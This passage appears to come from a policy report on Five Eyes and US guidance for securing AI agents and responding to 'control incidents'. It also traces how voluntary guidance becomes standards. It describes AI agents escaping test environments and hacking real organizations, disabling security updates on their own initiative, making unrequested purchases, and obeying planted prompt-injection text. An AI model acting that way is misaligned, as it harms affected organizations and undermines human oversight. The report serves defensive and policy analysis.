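The agencies have a good security reason for this. If nobody can reliably stop an agent from obeying planted text, an organization has to limit the damage by restricting what the agent can reach. Expanding that access slowly makes sense because mistakes are less harmful if they are discovered while the agent can do little. But the agencies know far more about break-ins than about what a particular company would gain from an agent, so the company is better placed to decide whether the gain is worth the risk.

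The agencies are inconsistent about whether the limit to low-risk tasks is permanent. In the introduction, they say organizations should "only" use agents for such tasks, but in the conclusion they say organizations should begin with them. Much of the guide, including the advice on human approval for high-stakes actions, would also be unnecessary if agents never did anything important. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) favored the looser reading in July, when it advised starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow.

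It is also hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. The Australian assistant harmed another customer while doing something as seemingly safe as booking a gym class. The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by their possible impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is probably the most practical test, because a company can often judge it without predicting how the agent will behave.

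The company with the procurement agent could begin by letting it draft orders for a person to check and send. An employee can delete a bad draft, but the company may never recover money sent to a thief. If the drafts were good, the company might let the agent pay existing suppliers up to $500, and withdraw that permission if errors increased. The company would also need staff who could still do the purchasing when the agent was unavailable.

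These measures would use up some of the savings that made the agent attractive. The agencies accept that cost, which would fall on the organizations that deploy agents.

### Too cautious, too general or too late?

Some readers took the guide as a strong warning against agents. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarized the advice as using agents only where "strictly necessary", which is stricter than what the agencies wrote. The consultancy Forrester, in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, approved of the caution and contrasted it with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), suggested also considering business priorities and the pace of innovation.

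Competition is part of the argument that the guide is too cautious. A week after the guide was published, China released its own policy on agents. Crowell & Moring reported that the policy sets out safety principles but also promotes rapid adoption, in support of a national strategy that aims for 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in May that attackers were already using AI to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Defending a network often involves sensitive data and urgent decisions, so a company that took the low-risk rule literally could not use agents for much of that work.

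In July, the Australian Signals Directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI, but in measured steps. Moving gradually is sensible because a defensive agent with too much access could do a great deal of damage. But it still leaves defenders at a disadvantage, because criminals do not have to worry about an agent breaking the victim's network.

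Other critics wanted more practical detail. TinyFish's *Governing the Hypothetical*, an article in a technology vendor's magazine, asks who should issue an agent's credentials, how long "short-lived" credentials should last, and what happens when the issuer is unreachable. On the first question, the agencies list several technologies and leave the choice to the organization. Under the guide's appendix, credentials should expire when the job is complete, which answers the second. The agencies also want agents to stop and alert a person in uncertain situations, which suggests an answer to the third.

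The Five Eyes guide has to be fairly general because it is for both small firms and military contractors, but more specific advice has followed. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to its technical standard for government AI. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* refers readers to a report with controls for different environments in which agents meet. A more serious problem is that the Five Eyes guide does not rank its more than 100 recommendations, so a small company with one agent may struggle to tell which few matter most.

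TinyFish also compares the guide to Basel II, international banking rules that let banks use their own models to calculate risk. Banks adjusted the models to satisfy the rules while borrowing more. A company could similarly call a sensitive task low-risk and claim to have followed the guide. It has little reason to do so now because the guide is voluntary, but that could change if customers or regulators demanded proof of compliance.

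The guide may also have come too late for many organizations. The agencies acknowledged that agents were already in use in critical infrastructure and defense. Crowell & Moring cited predictions by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company would run 150,000 agents within two years, while only 13% of organizations believed they had adequate governance for theirs.

Much of the advice still helps after an agent is in use. A company can list its agents, remove permissions they don't need and require approval for their riskiest actions. Restricting agents later is harder than limiting them from the start, because staff and other agents may already depend on that access. The agencies also continue to maintain the text, and Canada issued its own web edition in July and modified it in September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic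 AI* (2026).

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate described an OpenAI test in which models got out of their intended environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI had left off some of the usual safeguards for the test. Permissions protect an organization only if the software that enforces them works. The Directorate repeated the guide's advice to isolate agents and use several overlapping defenses, so that one failure does not expose everything.

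## AI as the source of an incident

The escape during the OpenAI test was one of several in the summer of 2026. Johnson reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also said their models had left test environments and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar cases. In these incidents AI systems carried out the attacks, whereas the earlier joint documents were mostly about protecting AI systems from attack.

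In October, the Center, CISA and a NIST office that began as the AI Safety Institute published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The three American bodies wrote its ten practices mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and added that the practices might also suit organizations that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, singled out unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

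No Five Eyes partner signed the document, perhaps because most of the companies it concerns are American. The text uses the term "SI agents", following the September order on terminology, for the same kind of system the May guide covered.

### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits must define the agent's task or ensure that people can oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organization.

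The limits can be explicit or implicit. A company that asks an agent to probe the security of a practice server may not think to forbid it from probing another company's systems. If the agent probed them, that would still be a control incident.

A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare printer prices, and the agent prepares an order for 40 printers. A clerk notices the order and deletes it before it goes out. The company loses nothing and learns that the agent can prepare orders when it only needed to read prices.

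NSA's (2026) announcement of the document defines a control incident more loosely, as a significant action with "real-world impacts" that falls outside "the user's intent". Taken literally, this would leave out cases where an agent broke its limits during a test but affected nothing outside the test, which the document counts as control incidents. It would also cover agents hijacked by an attacker, which the document excludes. An organization that counts its control incidents should use the document's definition, or its figures may not be comparable with those of other organizations.

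### Source and target

NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a system is the target of a cybersecurity incident as American law defines it.

If a thief copies a model's weights, the AI system is a target and there is no control incident. If an agent under test breaks into a third party's server without being told to, its developer has a control incident and the third party has a cybersecurity incident. An agent that moves a factory's robot arm without permission may cause a control incident without compromising any data.

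The two definitions overlap more than the footnote suggests. The legal definition includes violations of acceptable use policies and does not require a human culprit, so an agent that exceeds its permissions could easily meet both. The new term is still useful because it helps responders know where to look. After an ordinary break-in, they shut out the intruder and change the passwords. A control incident is caused by the organization's own software, which may do the same thing again when restarted.

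Japan's AI Safety Institute saw a similar gap, writing that existing incident response frameworks do not adequately address uncontrollable behavior or decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. An organization that cannot tell how far such a problem extends may shut down far more than it needs to. The frameworks the institute had in mind included SP 800-61, a general guide to incident response that NIST (2025) had recently revised. The American agencies built on that guide and added advice for AI agents.

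### Four test cases

The procurement agent changed a supplier's bank details because of a planted sentence. The company never wanted the change, but it would treat the event as a cyberattack, not a control incident. The agencies consider an action instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model, because an adversary gave the instruction.

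This exclusion separates attacks from unprompted behavior, which helps anyone studying either. But staff may not know which kind of incident they have until they find the planted text or have searched thoroughly without finding it. The agencies say only that an attack is not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so a single event could involve both an attack and unprompted behavior. For example, the attacker might ask the agent to change one account number, and the agent might also cancel the supplier's other contracts.

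An agent that makes a payment nobody asked for causes a control incident, and the agencies give unauthorized financial transactions as an example. The company would have had such an incident if the clerk had missed the order for 40 printers and the agent had paid $12,000 for them. Nobody directed the purchase, and a request to compare prices implies that the agent should not buy anything. Buying a single pen would probably not count, since the action has to be significant.

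An agent that does harm exactly as told falls outside the definition of a control incident. A debt collector might tell an agent to telephone elderly people every hour until they pay, or a criminal might order one to break into a hospital. An agent that obeys is fully under its user's control, even if the break-in is a cybersecurity incident for the hospital.

An event is harder to classify when the operator sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose the means. In one example from the May guide, an agent switches off security updates to keep a system running, though its operator never asked it to. If company policy requires the updates, this looks like a control incident, because the agent overrode a security measure on its own initiative. Without such a policy, the classification depends on what the goal implied, and reasonable people could disagree. The agencies advise operators to state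 an agent's task and its limits clearly, which would prevent some of these disputes.

The definition also excludes a model that gives bad advice but does not act on it. The model that told a man with chest pains to take an antacid did not go beyond its task, because he had asked it for advice.

NIST had considered a much broader idea of an incident at a workshop in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI (AI "as the object") and another for harm from its misuse or malfunction (AI "as the subject"). The second category included criminals using a model to help make a bioweapon, false statements by a model, and chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions. Control incidents are only part of that category.

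### Behavior that nobody intended

AI safety researchers have long worried that AI systems will do things nobody intended, even without an attacker. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The October guidance makes unintended AI actions part of ordinary incident response and sets a much lower threshold for what counts as an incident. An unwanted order for printers can qualify, and a company can handle it with logs, drills and severity scores.

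The term "control incident" is also easier to apply than "misalignment incident", which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, uses. A misaligned model pursues goals other than those its developers intended, so calling an event a misalignment incident implies a cause. Investigators can identify a control incident by comparing what an agent did with its instructions and limits, before they know why it did it.

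Press coverage was less neutral. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) used the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion. Under the agencies' definition, an agent that misunderstood a vague request could cause a control incident just as easily as one trying to deceive its developers.

### Whether the task was a good one

By this definition, an agent is under control if it stays within its operator's wishes, whatever those wishes are. For example, an insurer might tell an agent to reject valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to appeal. There would be no control incident if the agent followed this instruction, but there might be one if it paid the claims instead, even though customers would be better off.

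The definition also excludes some unintentional failures. In-Q-Tel listed discrimination, opaqueness and "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional AI failures, and a control incident is closest to the last of these. An agent that sorts job applications might rank women lower without anyone intending it, while still doing only the sorting it was supposed to do.

As with the hospital, the agencies could reasonably reply that such questions belong to other institutions. Responders also need a quick test, and they can check an agent's actions against its instructions much faster than they can settle an ethical argument. These are good reasons for a narrow definition, but a low count of control incidents would be weak evidence that a company's agents were safe, because the agents could do a great deal of harm that the definition doesn't cover.

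Companies may have their own reasons to prefer a narrow definition. At the May workshop, the head of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, spoke about the difficulty of recording accidents. McGregor (2026) pointed out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that companies need such records to improve their products, but that product liability makes the subject politically challenging. Security is commercially simpler because companies already cooperate on it. This suggests that developers will find it easier to talk about control incidents than about accidents in general, though it does not show why the agencies chose their definition.

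### The five stages

NIST, NSA and CISA divide their ten practices into five stages:

- Prepare: design technical controls, and get the organization and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself is sound.
- Respond: collect and analyze evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume work.
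- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly.

In general, the technical measures involve restricting what agents can reach, watching what they do and being able to stop them quickly.

The guidance also recommends that organizations hold drills and decide beforehand what counts as an incident and how to score its severity. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now two companies might grade the same event quite differently. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after learning of the risks. This makes sense because stopping a large training run is expensive, and an engineer may hesitate to do it alone.

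The agencies also encourage developers to work with independent outside auditors. Critics have complained that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and asked why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. Developers seem to need both for a control incident, because a security firm is well placed to find out how an agent got into a server, but people who study the behavior of AI models are probably better at judging whether the agent will try again.

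### Telling victims, the government and the public

The last three practices concern people outside the organization. Like the rest, they are voluntary, though other laws or contracts may require a developer to notify the government or the public. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, key details of the federal reporting requirements for critical infrastructure remained uncertain in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

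The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, had told the May workshop to keep reporting separate from other kinds of communication. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to an authority within a set time, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent future harm. FMF warned against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report and deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

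The warning is fair, although developers have an obvious interest in long deadlines. Early accounts can be wrong, as the sheriff's was at Oldsmar. But if an agent has broken into a business's server, the business needs to know before anyone has finished an analysis. A developer could send a short alert at once and a full account later.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, and they recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. But a victim can use that channel only after working out whose agent was responsible, which may be impossible from its own records. Until then, the victim depends on the developer to notice the incident and choose to get in touch.

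### What the May workshop left unsettled

More than 400 people attended the workshop on May 14. NIST published its report on November 2, about two weeks after the October guidance. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the long list of work NIST still had to do includes updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also needs to work on monitoring, evidence and information sharing, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

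The definition of a control incident depends on what the operator wanted, and therefore on who was responsible for operating the system. Suppose one company trains a model, a second turns it into a booking agent, and a dentist uses the agent to manage appointments. The agent then cancels a patient's root canal to make room for someone else. The operator could be the dentist or the second company, and they may have set different limits. The model's records may be at one company, the agent's at another and the appointment book at the dentist's office. The parties have to settle who will combine these records and who will tell the patient.

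NIST's plans would extend incident response to some cases the October definition excludes. Raunak and Cihon proposed one project on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. It might cover dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, but probably not an agent's unfair ranking of job applicants.

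## How voluntary guidance acquires force

NIST's plans would add to a large body of voluntary advice on AI. Other institutions can make such advice harder to ignore by using it in their own standards and rules. In just over two years, the November 2023 guidelines became the basis of a British code of practice and then of a European standard. In the United States, Congress has ordered security rules for military AI contractors, and those rules may draw on the joint guidance. Neither process has yet made the guidance law.

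### Four meanings of "voluntary"

People who call a document voluntary may mean any of four things:

- No legal duty. No law or contract requires an organization to follow the document.
- No penalty. Nobody punishes an organization for ignoring it. A duty can exist without a penalty, as when Congress sets an official a deadline and attaches no consequence to missing it.
- No inspection. Nobody outside the organization checks what it does. Some military contractors have a duty to protect sensitive data but assess themselves.
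- No practical pressure. An organization loses nothing by ignoring the document, because its customers, insurers and courts don't care.

The April 2024 joint guidance imposes no duties or penalties and provides for no inspections. Any practical pressure depends on who else uses it. The company that sells the hospital its X-ray model is free to ignore the guidance, but if the hospital copies the advice into its contract, the company must agree to follow it or lose the sale. Once the company signs, it has a legal duty to follow the advice, may owe damages for a breach, and may have to let the hospital inspect its work.

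### Repetition in later documents

Repeating a recommendation is the simplest way to strengthen it. The Center and its partners did this in April 2024 by linking much of their advice to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals. The British code cites the 2023 guidelines beside seven of its 13 principles.

A security chief who finds the same precaution in three official documents will have trouble explaining why the company skipped it, even though repetition creates no legal duty. Repetition can also make advice look better supported than it is, because agencies that cite one another have not tested the advice again.

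Some guidance also reaches companies through their customers. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) advises a company that works with an outside provider to make sure the provider follows the code too. When a company chooses to follow the code, its suppliers may therefore have to follow it as a condition of business.

### Contracts with the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued an AI purchasing policy that agencies could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, October 1, 2026). A clause that GSA had proposed earlier would have required contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, according to Crowell & Moring. The joint documents only recommend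 keeping good logs, but a clause like this one would let the government enforce that advice.

The US Congress went further for military suppliers in December 2025. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense act, requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover risks including data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The secretary must then change the contracting rules, or take similar action, to make companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems follow it. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of National Security Systems.

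The section requires the department to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. It gives one NIST series as an example but does not mention the joint guidance. Crowell & Moring thought the May 2026 guide on agents "may well inform" the new requirements. The secretary must also weigh security against slower AI development, so a recommendation could become weaker when it is written into a contract.

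The AI rules could also take years. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for the rules. It wants the department to build on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain sensitive data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) noted that CMMC began with the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and that the department finalized it only in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in about 2031.

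In July 2026 the department suspended CMMC Phase II, due in November, after concerns about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). Phase II would have brought in outside assessors for many contracts. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that the Phase I self-assessments remain in place, so many contractors still have a duty but no outside inspection. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggested that the department halted the program partly because companies were struggling to meet the existing standards. If so, making the AI guidance compulsory would not be enough to make contractors follow it.

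Lawmakers have not decided to rely on mandatory rules. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary create both reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Reasonable care

Guidance can also matter after something has gone wrong. If an attacker steals patients' records through the hospital's X-ray model and the patients sue, their lawyers could argue that the hospital failed to take reasonable care because it skipped precautions that security agencies in five countries had publicly recommended. An insurer could also ask about those precautions before selling the hospital a policy, and charge more if the hospital hasn't taken them.

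The hospital could reply that the agencies themselves had warned that their practices might not fit every environment.

Lawyers are already preparing for such arguments. Crowell & Moring advised companies to check their agents against two published threat catalogs that the May 2026 guide mentions, partly to create a "defensible record" that they had considered the risks. The firm evidently expects someone to ask for that record, but it cited no court or insurer that had judged a company by the guidance.

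### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The British government took the most direct route from advice to a formal standard. On May 15, 2024, it published a draft code of practice in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. It based the draft on the November 2023 guidelines, which CISA had described as "essential recommendations", and said from the start that it wanted the code to become a global standard.

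In 2023 the agencies advised providers to document their data, models and prompts, but in this draft the government wrote that developers "shall document" them. It adopted the standards bodies' convention of using "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation.

The code defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explained that anyone who wants to adhere to the code is expected to meet at least all the "shall" provisions. A company can therefore ignore the whole code, but it cannot skip any of the "shall" provisions and honestly claim to follow the code.

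The government received 123 responses to the draft. Of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a code and a standard, and 11% opposed it. Some respondents wanted compulsory rules immediately. The final code, published on January 31, 2025, made some provisions stricter and relaxed others:

| Subject | Draft code, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 | European standard, December 2025 |
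|---|---|---|---|
| Providing hashes so that others can check a model's components | should | shall | shall |
| Giving users guidance on the system | should | shall | shall |
| Telling users about its limits and likely failures | should | shall | shall |
| Being able to restore the system to a known good state | shall | should | should |
| Treating a major update as a new version | should | should | should |

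The government also dropped a requirement to review training material every six months and a recommendation to use red teams, after complaints that the draft was too prescriptive. It added a 13th principle on disposing of data and models. It rejected requests to cover ethics, bias and safety, saying that other officials dealt with them.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a version of the code as a technical specification in April 2025. It adopted the text as a European standard on December 8, 2025, after a three-month approval procedure. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is so close to the British original that one definition still refers to "the voluntary Code".

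The change of status mainly affects standards bodies. The national bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can still ignore the standard. ETSI lists the 2023 guidelines among references that may be useful but are not needed to conform to it. A company that follows the standard may therefore carry out much of the Five Eyes advice without reading a Five Eyes document.

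The standard could acquire more force through European Union law. When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal for a particular law, the authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough, so following the standard is easier.

ETSI's standard does not appear to have this status. Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. The standard intended to support the EU's AI Act is a separate document, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which was still a draft in July 2026.

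ETSI's version is nevertheless easier to enforce by contract than the 2023 guidelines. A buyer can ask for "EN 304 223" and know which provisions are requirements. ETSI also has a companion document on assessing conformance, which an outside inspector can use.

The British government also kept the option of legislating. In the 2024 draft, it said it would monitor how many organizations adopted the code and consider whether AI needed regulation. A voluntary 2018 code on internet-connected consumer devices had already led to what the government called the world's first enforceable security requirements for such products. techUK, a technology trade association, attributed that change to a lack of adherence to the voluntary code. Companies that want to avoid a law on AI security therefore have a reason to follow the AI code while it is still optional.

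### Evidence on who follows the advice

In a 2025 study, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 52 guidance documents from governments, standards bodies, companies, think tanks and universities. The documents contained 7,741 recommendations, about 150 each, which the researchers reduced to 258 in 34 topic areas. That is 30 original recommendations for each one in the final list, which suggests a great deal of overlap. The ratio is not an exact measure, since combining similar recommendations can hide real differences between them.

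*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), the follow-up study, gathered more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources on how to carry out the 258 recommendations. The researchers sorted the practical steps by when an organization should take them, which part of the AI system or organization they concern, and which team would probably do the work. Neither study shows how many organizations follow the advice.

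A survey for the British government covered 350 businesses that were using AI or considering it. The government published the findings with the draft code in May 2024. Of these businesses, 47% had no cybersecurity practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI companies, 39% said no and 33% did not know.

These figures probably exaggerate the neglect. A business that protects its AI system with the same passwords, logs and backups as its other systems could truthfully report no practices specifically for AI, even though the agencies recommend much the same precautions. The survey also appeared only six months after the first joint guidelines, so businesses had had little time to act on them.

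The European standard sets a narrower but firmer test, under which developers and operators "shall" publish a policy on reporting security flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors had no public channel for such reports, and those vendors would probably not have met this requirement.

None of these studies measures the effect of the joint guidance. A company may limit access to its model because NSA recommended it, because a customer insisted, or because its engineers do so routinely. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar organizations that did and did not use a document, or study the same organizations before and after they started using it. Ideally they would count successful attacks as well as written policies. NCSC and CISA invited feedback on how organizations had implemented the 2023 guidelines, but such feedback comes mostly from people who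 have read them.

### Too much advice, or one text for many countries

Crichton and colleagues list five complaints about AI guidance in general. There is too much of it, it comes from many sources that overlap and sometimes conflict, and its language is hard to understand. It also sets goals without explaining how to reach them and gives the same advice to very different organizations. Each new joint document risks adding to the excess of guidance.

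Respondents disagreed about whether the draft British code was detailed enough, with 45% saying yes and 32% saying no. techUK relayed an objection to more detail, that a code of practice should offer principles or recommendations rather than prescriptive requirements. The government kept the code short and moved the detail into a separate implementation guide, which helped companies that wanted instructions but gave them another document to read.

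Shared wording saves work, which is the best reply to the complaint about volume. If each of the five countries wrote its own rules, a company selling in all of them would have to compare five texts and might have to prove the same thing five times. The UK government predicted that many early adopters of its code would already comply at least partly with the later standard, a safe prediction because the two texts are nearly identical.

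The saving depends on new documents replacing old ones. Europe's national standards bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards, which should leave companies with fewer texts to compare. Companies that also need the separate standard for the AI Act will have more to compare. Shared wording also doesn't reduce the cost of the precautions themselves. When the British government asked organizations how the code would affect them, 62% of the 65 that answered expected financial or other effects, though very few gave figures.

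Advice also tends to become more general when many countries have to agree on it. They can accept that developers should test their models, but would find it much harder to agree on which tests to run and how often. A common text is probably worth the vagueness for an international company, but probably not for a small hospital in one country.

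## Declaring an emergency and managing by routine

Customers and standards bodies can make security advice harder to ignore without anyone calling AI a national emergency. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies came closer to calling it one on June 22, 2026, when they warned that AI would transform hacking within months. International relations scholars have two main accounts of how an issue becomes a security matter, one based on declarations and the other on officials' routine work. The June warning sounds like a declaration, but its signatories asked mostly for ordinary cyber defense.

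### Security as a declaration

In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver compared using the word "security" to making a promise. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. In the same way, Wæver argued, a state representative who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use "whatever means are necessary" to stop it, which he called securitization.

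Wæver developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. In their version, securitization has five parts:

- A speaker with authority, usually a political leader or senior official.
- A threatened object, such as a state or nation, which the theorists call the "referent object".
- An existential threat, meaning one that could destroy the object or end its independence.
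- An audience that accepts the speaker's claim.
- Measures beyond normal politics, such as suspending a right or bypassing a vote.

*Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, published by E-International Relations, quotes a 1998 definition of securitization in which the speaker has to win support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". The audience has to be willing to tolerate those measures, even if the government never uses them. A speaker who fails to persuade anyone has made only a "securitizing move".

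The audience matters more in this version than it did in 1995, when Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". Adding an audience makes the theory more realistic but harder to apply, because a researcher has to work out who the audience was and what it accepted.

Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, applied the theory to Estonia. In 2007 the Estonian government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn, and many ethnic Russians protested. Attackers then brought down the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The defense minister called it "a national security situation", and a government consultant described the country's networks as part of its independence.

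Estonia only partly convinced its NATO allies, the main foreign audience. NATO sent experts and later supported a cyber defense center in Tallinn, but it did not treat the attacks as military action against a member. The attacks had killed no one, and nobody could trace them to the Russian government. Hansen and Nissenbaum considered this a partly successful securitization.

Under the theory, a government can securitize a real threat or an imaginary one, so a researcher who concludes that officials have securitized AI is not claiming that they exaggerated the danger. Wæver still worried about securitization, because a security label gives the state a larger role in solving a problem and people in power can use the label for their own purposes.

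### Security as office work

Other scholars thought the focus on declarations missed most of what security officials do. Hansen and Nissenbaum credit Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans with drawing attention to the "everyday, ordinary practices" of security professionals. Bigo, whose main example was immigration, argued that professionals who had gained legitimacy by fighting terrorists and criminals transferred that legitimacy to their work against other people, including those who cross borders.

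A border agency might keep the names of people who have overstayed a visa in the same database as wanted criminals. A student who once left two days late could then return, be flagged to an officer, and spend four hours answering questions. This could happen without any minister giving a speech about students, because a designer chose the database's categories, a clerk entered her name, and the officer followed the procedure.

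In *What's in an act?* (2011), Huysmans called such practices and devices "little security nothings" because they seem banal. He argued that they had largely displaced dramatic declarations and asked what a political act could be when security works this way. The student has the same difficulty, because she could campaign against a minister's speech but would find it much harder to know whom to blame for a field in a database.

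Thierry Balzacq's work falls between the two accounts. He kept the roles of speaker and audience, and argued that a speaker succeeds by connecting with the audience's feelings, needs and interests. He also studied the policy tools that officials use, such as databases and regulations, because a tool can carry assumptions about who is dangerous long after people have forgotten the speech that introduced it.

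The practice-based account can explain security measures that nobody announced, but it also lets a researcher find securitization almost anywhere. If everything security professionals do counts, so does a police station's vacation schedule. Wæver similarly complained that very broad definitions of security could become so inclusive that they meant nothing. A reasonable minimum is that a procedure must change how officials treat somebody or something, which would include the student's red flag but exclude the vacation schedule.

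### Leaving it to the experts

Officials can also take an issue out of political debate without calling it an emergency. Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term "technification" to mean presenting an issue as one that requires expert knowledge, while assuming that the goals the technology serves are politically neutral.

Suppose a county plans to replace paper ballots with voting machines. Officials tell residents that the only question is whether the machines' encryption meets a technical standard, and leave the decision to a committee of engineers. Some residents might prefer paper even if the encryption is perfect, because it lets them watch people count the votes. The officials have treated a political choice as a technical one, but they have not declared an emergency or broken a rule. If they had instead announced that foreign hackers were about to destroy the country's democracy, and asked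 residents to let them cancel a legally required hearing, they would have made a securitizing move.

The two can also work together. During the attacks on Estonia, newspapers relied heavily on computer experts, who claimed, among other things, that the attackers had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. Such figures made the danger seem greater, and few readers could check them. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought technification is in some ways harder to oppose than an open declaration of emergency, because a declaration at least draws attention to what the government is doing in the name of security.

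### Governing a standing risk

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threats, which are direct causes of harm such as an approaching army, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. Treating an issue as a risk, which Corry calls riskification, leads to long-term precautions rather than emergency action.

Climate change was Corry's main example. If a river is about to flood a town, the government might treat the flood as a threat, ordering everyone out that night and sending soldiers to stack sandbags. A government that treated flooding as a risk would stop people from building on low ground, strengthen the riverbanks and continue the work for decades, including in dry years.

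Corry considered riskification separate from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. For example, the government need not suspend any rules, but the precautions may never end. Residents can see when a flood is over and demand their normal rights back, but there is no comparable moment when a town stops being at risk.

### The warning of June 22

The leaders' warning followed two months of concern about Mythos, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. In April 2026, the company said the models had an unprecedented ability to find flaws in software, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Reuters reported that officials were also increasingly concerned about models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

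In June, Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5. Days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models. This was the suspension the Congressional Research Service mentioned in its report on the government's testing program. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the ban led Anthropic to freeze almost all access worldwide.

In a three-page warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted that the most advanced AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Near the end, they wrote that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years". The forecast about AI's abilities is alarming, but a company could respond to the remark about assumptions by reviewing its plans every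 few months.

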